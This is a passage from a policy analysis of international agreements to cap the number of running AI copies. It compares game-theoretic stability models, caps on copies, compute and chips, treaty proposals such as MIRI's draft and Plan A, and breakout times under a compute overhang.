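A country gains *C* − *R* = 1.5 from cooperation, so it will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, the required monitoring costs each country 0.86. If the price doubled, monitoring would cost each country 1.72, and both would prefer to race. A shorter response window also raises the cost, and Gan expects the window to shrink during a pause, as a later section explains.

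By the same arithmetic, monitoring a copy limit could cost states more than they gain from it. If each state loses 0.5 in output, it gains only 1.0 from cooperating, while the monitoring needed to deter a breach now costs about 1.8. With Gan's original payoffs, a 90% chance of catching a breach in time, which is more than deterrence requires, would cost each country 5.2, over three times what either would pay. These figures depend on an assumed price, but they show that an agreement can fail even when inspectors know how to detect a breach.

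Both countries must pass both tests, so the one with less to gain determines whether the agreement holds. If a weaker country expects 40% of the control in an open race or a joint pause, instead of half, the chance of detection needed to deter it from breaking the limit rises from 32% to 43%. It is also willing to give up less to keep the limit. A limit that preserves one side's advantage is therefore harder to sustain than an equal one.

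### Would the other side really start racing again?

The risk of getting caught deters a party from breaking the limit only if it believes the other side will respond. Once one side has broken the limit, the other can keep complying alone and get *S*, or join the race and get *R*. With Gan's values, *R* is 1.0 and *S* is 0.6, so the threat to race is credible.

Greater fear of catastrophe can undo this. If an open race carried a 54% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%, and nothing else changed, *R* would fall just below *S*. The victim would then rather let its rival win than join the race and raise the danger from 20% to 54%. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Better inspections wouldn't help, because the violator could break the limit openly and the victim still wouldn't join the race.

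Gan's own simulation has this problem. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% for an immediate race and 2.3% for a completed three-year pause. With those risks, the leading country would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat to respond isn't credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after about six months. At the assumed monitoring price, the agreement can hold from then until about month ten. In a safer version, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperation that they almost immediately stop being willing to pay for monitoring.

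Under a copy limit, a state with idle chips could respond to a violation by quickly resuming copying, but it would also have to be willing to do so. Other penalties might be more credible if they hurt the violator without adding to the danger. A later section compares them.

Even if an agreement passes all these tests, racing remains an equilibrium. A state that expects its rival to break out does better to break out too, because complying gets it at best *R*, if it catches the breach in time, and *S* otherwise. So cooperation is possible when Gan's conditions hold, but two states might not choose it.

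Fudenberg and Koh examine how much trust the choice requires. In their earlier model, each of two firms can stop developing AI for good, but neither is sure whether its rival is rational or a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, both immediate stopping and an endless race are equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Stopping is permanent in the model, but a state can reverse a copy limit, so it risks less if it complies and its rival does not.

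### A stability test based on the odds of winning

A different model comes from a proposal to build monitoring into AI chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose enclosing the chips in tamper-proof casings, together with a small processor that could report how the owner uses the chip or block uses that break agreed rules. In the companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask when two powers would keep an agreement on such rules.

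They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. *U* is the value of winning a race for AI dominance, *D* is the chance that an uncoordinated race ends in catastrophe, and *W* is the chance that the first to defect wins, assuming no catastrophe. Losing the race is worth nothing, the same as catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

*U* × (1 − *D*) × *W* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the current balance of power (*U* = 1.5) and an uncoordinated race has a 10% chance of catastrophe (*D* = 10%), the agreement is stable as long as *W* is below 74%, which Aarne and Petrie round to 75%. A higher *D* or a lower *U* makes it more stable. They once describe *U* as at least 1.5, but their calculation requires it to be at most 1.5. They also misstate how dangerous a race must be for defection never to be worthwhile. Their formula implies that *D* must exceed 1 − 1/*U*, which is one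 third when *U* is 1.5.

The result is very sensitive to *U*. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, *W* must stay below 56% for the agreement to hold. Fast detection can lower *W* only to about 50%, where neither side has a head start. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, no inspection system can stabilise the agreement once *U* exceeds about 2.2, because the states would prefer even an evenly matched race to cooperation.

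Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than die in a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest safe value of *W* would fall from 74% to 68%, a stricter condition that might still be met.

Joining also has to be worthwhile. A leading state that gives itself an 80% chance of winning an open race would stay out if *U* is 1.5 and *D* is 10%, since racing is worth 1.08 to it. It would join if it thought *D* was above about 17%, or if its rival offered enough concessions.

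An agreement may be more stable if chips only report a breach than if they block it. If a state finds a way around a block, its rivals' chips are still locked, so the violator's head start grows while the rivals work out how to unlock them. If the chips only report breaches, rivals can respond at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore lean towards reporting, though they warn that such an agreement could collapse suddenly, because everyone would have a compute overhang, meaning a stock of unrestricted chips that they could immediately switch to forbidden uses.

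For copy limits, the hardest number to estimate is *W*, the defector's chance of winning. If extra copies add little advantage, *W* might be only slightly above one half, and the agreement could survive slow inspections. If a larger fleet of copies can settle the contest in one attack, *W* could be close to 1, and the agreement would be stable only if states thought an uncoordinated race was very dangerous or saw little benefit in winning it.

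### When transparency makes matters worse

So far, better information has always helped, but inspections also show rivals how strong the others are, which can change how they behave. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can move faster in a race by taking less care over safety. Learning about rivals' capabilities can lead states to compete less if they find they are far apart, or harder if they find they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

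A copy limit that gives every state the same quota would deliberately narrow the gap between rivals. That makes the limit fairer, but if it collapsed, the states would start the race nearly level and would know it, and such a race could be more dangerous than an uneven one.

Faster detection can discourage restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped has less reason to stop first, because it can keep going and wait for confirmation. When trust is moderate, faster detection can therefore remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, though still faster detection restores it.

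Inspections can also expose a state to attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who counts the copies in a data centre may also learn its location, its defences and what the copies are working on. Gan's model leaves out this risk and includes only the resources that monitoring uses. If the harm to security were as large as the burden of providing those resources, the total burden would double, and neither country in Gan's example would join.

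Petrie and colleagues propose chips that could prove an owner had stayed below a threshold without revealing the exact amount of computing or what it was for. A state could then show that it kept the limit while revealing much less that an enemy could use. Nobody has yet built such chips to a standard that rival governments would trust, and Petrie and colleagues say this could take several years.

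### Many firms under one government

Firms in the same country play a version of this game with more players. Fear restrains a small firm less than it restrains a state. A firm that has a tenth of the country's copies and doubles them adds perhaps a tenth of the danger that a nationwide doubling would, but it keeps most of the profit. *T* may therefore exceed *C* for the firm even if the government would be too frightened to break out.

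Trust is also harder to maintain in a larger group. If 20 firms each have an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is only 36%. Fudenberg and Koh show that group size matters less when every firm immediately sees the others stop, because each can then expect the rest to stop if it does. Firms can't rely on this when others hide how many copies they run.

Unlike rival states, a government can punish the firm that breaks the limit while the others keep complying, so enforcing the limit doesn't mean abandoning it. It can also leave the violator worse off than in an open race, for example by seizing its chips. If *L* is what a caught firm is left with, the test becomes *p* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *L*). With Gan's values for *T* and *C*, and *L* at zero, the required chance of detection falls from 32% to 22%. Firms might welcome a cap that keeps prices high and newcomers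 out, and critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

This assumes that the government wants to catch firms that break the limit. It may not want to if it profits from their extra copies, so the firms' compliance depends on whether the government has its own reason to keep the international limit.

Even an honest government will hesitate to restrain its firms if a foreign rival is racing. In Gan's simulation, labs that coordinated and faced no foreign competitor would put only 0.06% of their computing into capability research, which would bring the domestic chance of catastrophe down to 6%. But if they kept to that share, a foreign rival racing from behind would overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead until they finish, they would have to put about 0.85% of their computing into capability research, roughly 14 times as much,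 and the global chance of catastrophe would be 72%.

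## Should the limit apply to copies, computing work or chips?

An actor may be able to follow the wording of a copy limit and still get much of what it would have gained by breaking it. The models in the last section leave this out because they treat breaking a limit as a yes-or-no choice. How much the actor can gain this way depends on what the limit counts. Negotiators could cap the number of copies that run at once, the computing work those copies do, the chips allowed to run them, or all the AI chips an actor owns.

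### Capping the number of copies

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, about twice the rate that Epoch AI's estimates imply for OpenAI's chips in 2025. The company could run 2 million copies at 50 tokens a second each, or 200,000 copies at 500. It could also switch to a model ten times as large, which needs about ten times as much arithmetic for each token.

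| What the company runs | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow copies | 2 million | 50 | 100 million |
| Fast copies | 200,000 | 500 | 100 million |
| Slow copies of a model ten times as large | 200,000 | 50 | 10 million |

All three options use the chips fully. If a treaty capped the company at 200,000 copies, it could run them faster without losing output. It might gain, because fast copies finish sooner when each step depends on the one before. Or it could use the larger model, which writes a tenth as much but may succeed at jobs that the smaller one fails. A cap on the number of copies therefore favours running fewer copies that are each faster or larger.

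Real chips produce less in total when they run fewer copies at higher speed. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each round of tokens, and with fewer copies in the batch, the same reading yields less output. If raising the speed to 500 tokens a second halved each chip's output, the company could run only 100,000 copies at that speed. Each copy also has a top speed, however few others share its chips. A very low cap on copies would therefore still reduce the company's output. With only 1,000 copies of this model, each would have to write 100,000 tokens a second to keep the chips busy.

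Inspectors would also need a rule for what counts as one copy. An owner could have one process work on ten tasks in turn, or have an agent start helpers that run for a few seconds each. Any such rule would give owners a reason to redesign their software to lower the count.

Limiting the number of copies still makes sense where the number matters. Bostrom and Shulman worried about digital minds that vote or draw a basic income, and a mind that thinks ten times as fast would presumably still get one vote. But a headcount is a poor unit for a state that fears its rival's AI workforce, because it doesn't measure how much work the copies can do.

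### Capping the work

Under a cap on tokens, the company gains nothing by replacing slow copies with fast ones, because both fleets produce 100 million tokens a second. But it could meet a 90% cut in tokens by moving to the larger model while still using every chip. Developers could also build models that do more calculation per token or fit more text into each token.

A cap on arithmetic operations covers both speed and size, but owners can still make their models more efficient. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that training a model to a given level of ability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. If the operations needed to run such a model fell as fast, a fixed cap would allow 27 times as many equally able copies after three years. Members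 would have to keep tightening the cap and agree on how quickly.

Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer might claim that less precise operations should count for less. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues closes this smaller gap by counting training operations either by their 16-bit equivalent or by their raw total, whichever is higher. A cap on running copies could use the same rule.

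A cap on computing work should set hourly or daily limits as well as a yearly one. A yearly budget that supports a million copies all year could instead support 12 million for one month, if the owner had enough chips, and a month might be long enough for a decisive cyberattack.

Neither a cap on numbers nor a cap on work removes any hardware, so both leave a compute overhang.

### Capping the chips

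Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, which makes them easier to count than processes or operations. A limit could cap only the chips allowed to run agents, leaving the owner free to use the rest for training, experiments or ordinary chatbots. The owner would probably run agents on its newest chips and use the others to train better models for those agents. It might also relabel some agents as chatbots.

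Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for larger memories. A model with 140 gigabytes of weights leaves only 20 gigabytes free on two H100s for the copies' own tasks. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two of them leave 142 gigabytes free, about seven times as much, and still count as two H100-equivalents. The extra copies would have to share the same arithmetic capacity, but a cap on chips needs a memory limit too. Scher and colleagues include one in their treaty, though they did so to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run over many small sites.

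The broadest option is to cap all the AI chips an actor owns. This limits every use at once, but the owner could still move chips from other uses to running copies. OpenAI used an estimated half of its computing for inference in 2025, so under such a cap it could have roughly doubled its copies by giving up training and experiments. The cap would also have to cover rented chips, or a company could evade it by selling its data centres to a friendly firm and leasing them back.

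For states that fear each other's total output, a cap on chips with a memory limit looks like the best of these limits. It would restrict harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, and members would have to tighten it as chips and models improve. But to run many more copies than the cap is meant to allow, an actor would have to find a more efficient model or get more hardware, and other states would have some chance of noticing new hardware.

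### A treaty against large training runs

The closest existing designs for such a limit come from people who want to halt or slow the development of more capable AI, and none of these designs limits the number of copies.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work. Their November 2025 draft describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would also restrict research into better training methods.

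To enforce this, members would register every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared, monitored site within 120 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster too small to require registration would be of little use for forbidden training.

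Splitting chips among small sites would be more useful for running copies than for training a model. At a hypothetical 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 16 chips could run 320 copies at 50 tokens a second each, and a thousand such sites could run 320,000. The draft forbids owners to network small clusters for joint work. But copies working on separate tasks need far less contact than chips training one model together, so inspectors might struggle to show that the sites belonged to one fleet.

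Owners could run existing models as much as they liked inside the declared sites. Factories that accept monitoring could keep making chips, so the number of copies could keep growing. Scher and colleagues focus on training because controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". They accept that governments would have to control inference as well as training if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running.

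The main objection is that a state could break out too quickly, because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues raise this objection and acknowledge that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the coalition scrapped the chips and the supply chain. They reply that strong verification and the will to enforce the treaty should be enough, and that keeping the chips preserves safe uses of today's AI. This reply works better for a ban on training than it would for a copy limit. A state that breaks a training ban still has to train a model, which gives the others some time to respond, while one that breaks a copy limit already has the files and chips it needs to run more copies.

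### Plan A, which relies on many copies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, which recommends a course of events up to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) outlines the plan's deal between the United States and China. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to "whitesites", data centres that both sides audit. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same rate in both countries. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Millions to billions of copies then spend about ten years working on how to make more capable AI safe, among other tasks.

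Plan A therefore deliberately lets the number of copies grow. *Additional research for Plan A* explains that the plan holds back software but lets computing expand because a covert project can pick up new algorithms from abroad but can't get chips that way. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, the members let production of chips and robots grow by at most a factor of four a year. The American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, or 250 times what manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At 20 slow copies per chip, as in the example above, that would be 100 billion copies, or nearly 300 for every American.

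The plan also caps the chips used for inference. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, reports three worldwide caps, which depend on how much privacy users get. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents may serve consumers with a guarantee that the provider keeps no record of what they type. Another 100 million may run with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with none. These caps limit the number of copies only very loosely, because the largest is 5,000 times the total sold by the end of 2025.

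According to the critique, governments could read almost everything people do with AI, and nothing in the plan would force them to honour the privacy guarantees. In the comments, one of the plan's creators replies that it would still work if much more of the inference were private. He also thinks surveillance would be a greater danger without the deal, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about it. His concession about privacy helps the case for copy limits, because inspectors could check how many chips are running without reading what the copies write. They may need to look much more closely if they have to tell one copy from another, or an agent from a chatbot.

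Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, calls Plan A central planning by an elite that would cap the world's computing and robots. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the plan creates no central planner, because private companies would go on developing AI and regulators would ban only the most dangerous methods. It adds that the American government can already look into data centres, and that Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what it sees. That is a fair point about who gets to watch, but the government may seldom use this power now, and Plan A would make inspection routine.

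Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the growing stock of chips would speed up a race if the deal collapsed. The plan addresses this risk partly through each side's ability to destroy the other's chips, as thezvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

Members would also have to divide any cap among themselves. The review of Plan A finds no obvious formula for robots. A quota per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to quotas based on how many robots each country already has. With chips, the two countries would probably swap positions, because the United States has more of them. China has about four times as many people, so a quota per person would allow it about four times as many chips as the United States.

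The plan would not cap phones and home computers at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the plan's estimate that an actor would need 5 to 10% of the world's consumer hardware to train one frontier model. If production looked likely to roughly double, governments could require tradable permits, or chips that can't be used for training, though such chips might still run copies. Home computers are better suited to running small models than to training large ones, because copies working on separate tasks don't have to exchange data constantly.

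### Chips that enforce the rules

Petrie and colleagues propose tamper-proof casings and rule-enforcing processors that could support either treaty. The processor could block certain computations unless the owner held a current licence. It could also shut the chip down if the owner failed to install regular updates, perhaps every three months, and whoever set the rules could change that interval. If somebody opened the casing, the device would erase its secret keys and could also ruin the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

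The rules would determine whether copies multiplied. Petrie and colleagues mention limits on training, but a licence could just as well cover a fixed number of inference operations a month. Their processor could also encrypt a model's files so that only certain chips could open them. If 1,000 chips could open the files and each had room for 20 copies, the owner could run at most 20,000 copies of that model, however many other chips it had. The owner could still fill those other chips with different models, including ones anybody can download.

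Other hardware rules would leave copying unrestricted. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo lists "inference-only retrofit kits" among the devices engineers should build. Such a kit would stop a chip from training models but let it run as many copies as it could hold.

People usually doubt that self-enforcing chips can be secure against a government that has them in its own data centres. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is feasible, but admit that early ones may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Existing chips would also need new parts. Scher and colleagues hope engineers could retrofit these chips within one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were, but say they knew of no significant recent progress on the necessary technology.

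A state would also worry that its rivals could switch off its chips by withholding an update. Petrie and colleagues would allow different groups to control the rules, from the owner alone to a quorum of several states. A quorum would prevent a single hostile rival from switching off the chips, but not a coalition large enough to outvote the state.

### Removing the chips altogether

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, an essay from April 2026, proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in unaccounted-for chips. Countries would check one another's compliance, and might also have to watch former industry employees in case some set up again in secret.

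This is the only one of these designs that would directly reduce the number of copies, and nobody would have to inspect what the copies were doing. The breakout time would also be long. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

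*We need a hardware moratorium now* suggests a milder version, halting the production and sale of new AI chips for large training centres. It targets chip factories because they are harder to hide than data centres. Existing chips would stay in use until they wore out, so the number of copies could still rise as models became cheaper to run.

Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because dismantling them would end the benefits of today's AI along with the dangers. The essay argues that consumers would lose little else, since phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. It acknowledges that the effort is "bound to miss something", and that the problem will get worse as chips spread and downloadable models improve. It concludes that governments should act early, because those that wait may resort to mass surveillance or to bombing data centres.

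Chips that governments miss could be a serious problem for a copy limit. If governments failed to find 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, those 200,000 chips could run 4 million slow copies at the rate in the example. A fleet of that size would have been roughly comparable to OpenAI's in 2025, and it might have no rival once governments had dismantled the rest.

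## How quickly could a violator multiply its copies?

An actor that breaks a copy limit can run the extra copies on chips it already has, so the breakout time may be short. In nuclear arms control, where the term comes from, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to build it.

Before the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, American officials put the country's breakout time at two to three months. The deal aimed to lengthen it to about a year. Iran took about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, out of service and sent almost all its enriched uranium abroad. If Iran then broke the deal, inspectors would have time to notice and governments to respond.

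Breakout time is harder to estimate for a copy limit than for a nuclear weapon, because nobody knows how many copies would give a state a decisive advantage, whereas physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. Copies also have to do some work before they benefit their owner, so the breakout time must include both the time to start them and the time to get results.

### From the decision to the advantage

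A government may take months to decide to break a limit, and its rivals may see none of this. During that time, the government can choose tasks for the extra copies and test the software that will assign those tasks, using only the copies the limit allows. This preparation doesn't break the limit, so the breakout time starts only once the government has finished it.

The violator then has to free some chips, unless it has idle ones it can switch on. It can stop a training run within minutes, because developers regularly save a run's progress and can resume from the last save. It can stop serving customers just as fast, but they will notice.

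Loading the model is also quick. A 140-gigabyte model takes about 11 seconds to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second network link. If every server that has the model keeps sending it to one new server at a time, the number of servers with the model doubles every 11 seconds, and 10,000 servers have it in under three minutes. Real networks get congested and the software takes a while to start, but a well-prepared owner could probably finish within hours. Chips that already run the model for a chatbot service don't need to load anything.

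How soon the copies do useful work depends on the job. Copies that search software for flaws can all follow the same instructions, so they could start immediately. Copies developing a product need somebody to divide up the project, give them access to the right systems and help when they get stuck. A company that suddenly has many more agents may need weeks or months to arrange this.

Turning the copies' work into an advantage usually takes longest. A cyberattack might succeed within days, but a lead in research grows over months and new factories can take years. Rivals who notice the extra copies on the first day may therefore have months to respond, unless the violator made the copies to carry out an attack.

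### Ten times the copies by tomorrow

If an actor is allowed to run agents on only 10% of its chips, it could break the limit by using all of them and have ten times as many copies, possibly by the next day. An actor without spare chips would have to get new ones. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so it would take about 20 months if the actor's stock of chips doubled every six months, and about 40 months if it doubled every year.

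| Share of chips that may run agents | Increase in copies if the owner uses every chip | Time to grow as much with new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 to 12 months |
| 25% | 4 times | 12 to 24 months |
| 10% | 10 times | 20 to 40 months |
| 1% | 100 times | 40 to 80 months |

New chips might take even longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that larger projects will take longer to go from start to deployment.

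A stricter limit on how owners use their chips makes a violation more rewarding. If negotiators cut the share of chips that may run copies from 10% to 1%, there are fewer copies while everyone complies, but a violator can multiply its copies by 100 instead of 10. To avoid this, negotiators would have to remove chips as well.

The compute overhang also lets a violator get ahead much sooner than adding chips would. If research speed rises with the square root of the number of copies, ten times the copies do research 3.2 times as fast. After about five and a half months, the violator would be a year ahead of a rival that keeps to the limit. If it had to add chips instead, getting a year ahead would take about 17 months if it doubled them every six months, and about 25 months if it doubled them every year. The square root probably overstates how much extra copies speed up research, so all three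 times could be longer.

### What it costs to divert chips

Chips are expensive and soon out of date, so few owners would leave 90% of theirs idle. They would use them for other permitted work, and would have to give up some of that work to run extra copies.

An owner that moves chips from serving customers to running agents loses revenue, and a sudden shutdown of its services would be obvious to everybody. The first doubling costs the least and is the hardest to notice. If the owner raised the share of its chips that run agents from 10% to 20%, it would double its agents while taking only a ninth of the chips that everyone else uses. Customers might notice only slower answers. The owner could also run extra agents at night, when fewer people use its chatbots.

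Diverting chips from experiments to running agents speeds up research only up to a point. By Redwood Research's formula, a lab that starts with 10% of its chips running agents and 90% running experiments could make its research at most about 1.9 times as fast, by running agents on 55% of its chips. Beyond that point, it would lose more from running fewer experiments than it gained from extra agents. A violator that wanted to launch a cyberattack could ignore this tradeoff and run agents on every chip.

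Rules for AI research can create an overhang of this kind. One of Daniel Kokotajlo's near-term suggestions, listed by Rodriguez and Cox, would require companies to use 80% of their computing for customers and 20% for research and development. A company that broke this rule could immediately put five times as much computing into research, but only if it stopped serving its customers. That would deter most companies, though perhaps not one that expected to win an AI race within months.

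### The dry tinder objection

Plan A slows software far more than hardware, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summed it up as a call to "slow everything down". In July 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought objected that this would create an enormous compute overhang. He compares the plan to a city that has stopped a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems faster and faster.

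Davidson takes his numbers from the plan, in which the world's computing capacity grows about 100-fold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030. In 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would be 625 times as fast, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

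The result depends heavily on the fivefold estimate. Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of computing power, so ten times the computing power makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The explosion would then be 10 times as fast in 2033, when a year's progress would take about five weeks, and 100 times as fast in 2040, when it would take about four days. Some work also can't be sped up by adding chips. If that were 5% of the work, a year's progress would still take 19 days even if the rest went 600 times as fast. This makes Davidson's figure of a single day hard to believe, but 19 days would also give governments very little time to agree on a response.

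Under Plan A, companies have to publish their new algorithms, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Banned algorithms would pile up along with chips, and a violator could start using all of them almost at once. More and more companies and countries would also have enough chips and software to set off an intelligence explosion. Each would know that a rival might have superintelligence within a week of starting in secret, so each would be tempted to start first.

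How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could create a new danger.

Davidson objects that a violator could speed up AI research without starting any new copies. Plan A lets billions of copies run legally, and the violator could move them from their other jobs to work on better AI. The same problem would arise under a copy limit if the number of permitted copies stayed fixed while the number of chips grew. With 100 times as many chips, an actor that began with 10% of its chips running agents would need only 0.1% of them to run the same number of copies, so it could multiply its copies by 1,000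 overnight.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

Kokotajlo accepts the basic point. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he says that if the deal broke down, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing as before. By Davidson's figures, the world's computing would have grown a hundredfold by 2033 and ten-thousandfold by 2040.

He proposes making the growth reversible. If the deal fails, the data centres built since the deal began would be destroyed, so that the race resumes from roughly where it stood before. In Davidson's account of the plan, almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and almost all Chinese ones in Canada, within America's reach. If this worked, the two sides would have roughly as many chips as before the deal, and Davidson's multipliers would mostly disappear.

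Davidson doubts that other countries could destroy a violator's data centres in time. If an intelligence explosion takes a week, a country that needs several days to detect it may act too late. The violator could also copy its models and discoveries elsewhere before anyone destroyed the data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. Davidson worries most about whether a country would carry out its threat to destroy them, which a later section covers.

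Astral Codex Ten, which supports Plan A, accepts that a deal might not last and notes that the Iran deal "barely made it two years". That is one reason the plan aims to finish its safety work by about 2040. But chips would accumulate while the deal held, so its collapse would be most dangerous just before the plan was due to end, unless safety research had removed the danger by then.

### Why the response window shrinks

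Even if nobody cheats, countries that pause AI research gradually lose time to respond to a violation. Gan shows this with a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, there are fewer and fewer advances left to adopt, so a follower that secretly keeps going needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

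But computing power keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so a follower that waits a year before cheating has four times as much. By the square-root rule, its research is then twice as fast, and it catches up in 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it catches up in 5.7 months. The leader's advantage is by then the same as on the first day, but it has less than half the time to respond.

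| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of the necessary monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

When inspectors have less time to catch a violator, they have to monitor more closely, and the cost of monitoring rises towards 1.5, which is what each country gains from cooperating. It reaches that level when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter a violation costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

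An inspection schedule can go out of date in the same way. At the start of the pause, inspectors can take ten months to discover a violation and still be in time. But if the follower starts cheating in month 12, it will overtake the leader in less than ten months.

A copy limit would weaken over time in a similar way if it stayed fixed while the number of chips grew. If chips doubled every six months, a violator that could have multiplied its copies by 10 at the start could multiply them by 160 two years later. If the limit also stopped the growth in chips, the catch-up time in Gan's model would stay at 12 months.

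The date of 18.9 months deserves little confidence because Gan has no evidence for how much the two countries value survival and control. In the example, the leader also counts as having lost once the follower overtakes it. If only reaching the final level of capability first counted, the follower's breakout would never succeed. In the same simulation, a leader that did nothing for the whole planned 36-month pause would still get there first, in month 39.6, because its own research is much faster.

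### Similar rivals and costly monitoring

Gan changes the assumptions to see how long the agreement could hold in other cases.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | 10.9 |
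| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never holds |
| Both countries do the same safety research during the pause | 25.5 |

The agreement lasts longer if monitoring gets cheaper or if joint safety research makes cooperation more valuable. It is much more fragile between similar rivals. A follower that relies on the leader's discoveries slows down when the leader stops, but one that does its own research keeps going. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but an agreement could at least begin if the price were halved.

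If two countries start with equally capable AI, either one gets ahead as soon as it cheats, so Gan has to ask how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country would make in the first 12 months of a race, the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If it equals only the first six months' progress, the agreement can't hold at all.

By Gan's reasoning, treaties that try to make the sides equal leave both countries less time to respond to a violation. Forethought gives figures for Plan A in which China has a tenth as much computing as the United States before the deal and more than half as much by 2040. Sharing all research would also bring China's algorithms level with those of the United States. However, China may not sign without such terms.

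### What would give the others more time

The most direct way to lengthen the breakout time is to remove chips. If the actor in the central example gave up half its chips but was still allowed to run as many copies as before, breaking the limit would multiply its copies by five instead of ten. It would need another six to twelve months of chip growth to make up the difference. Each further halving would add about the same amount of time, until the actor had only enough chips for the copies it is allowed to run.

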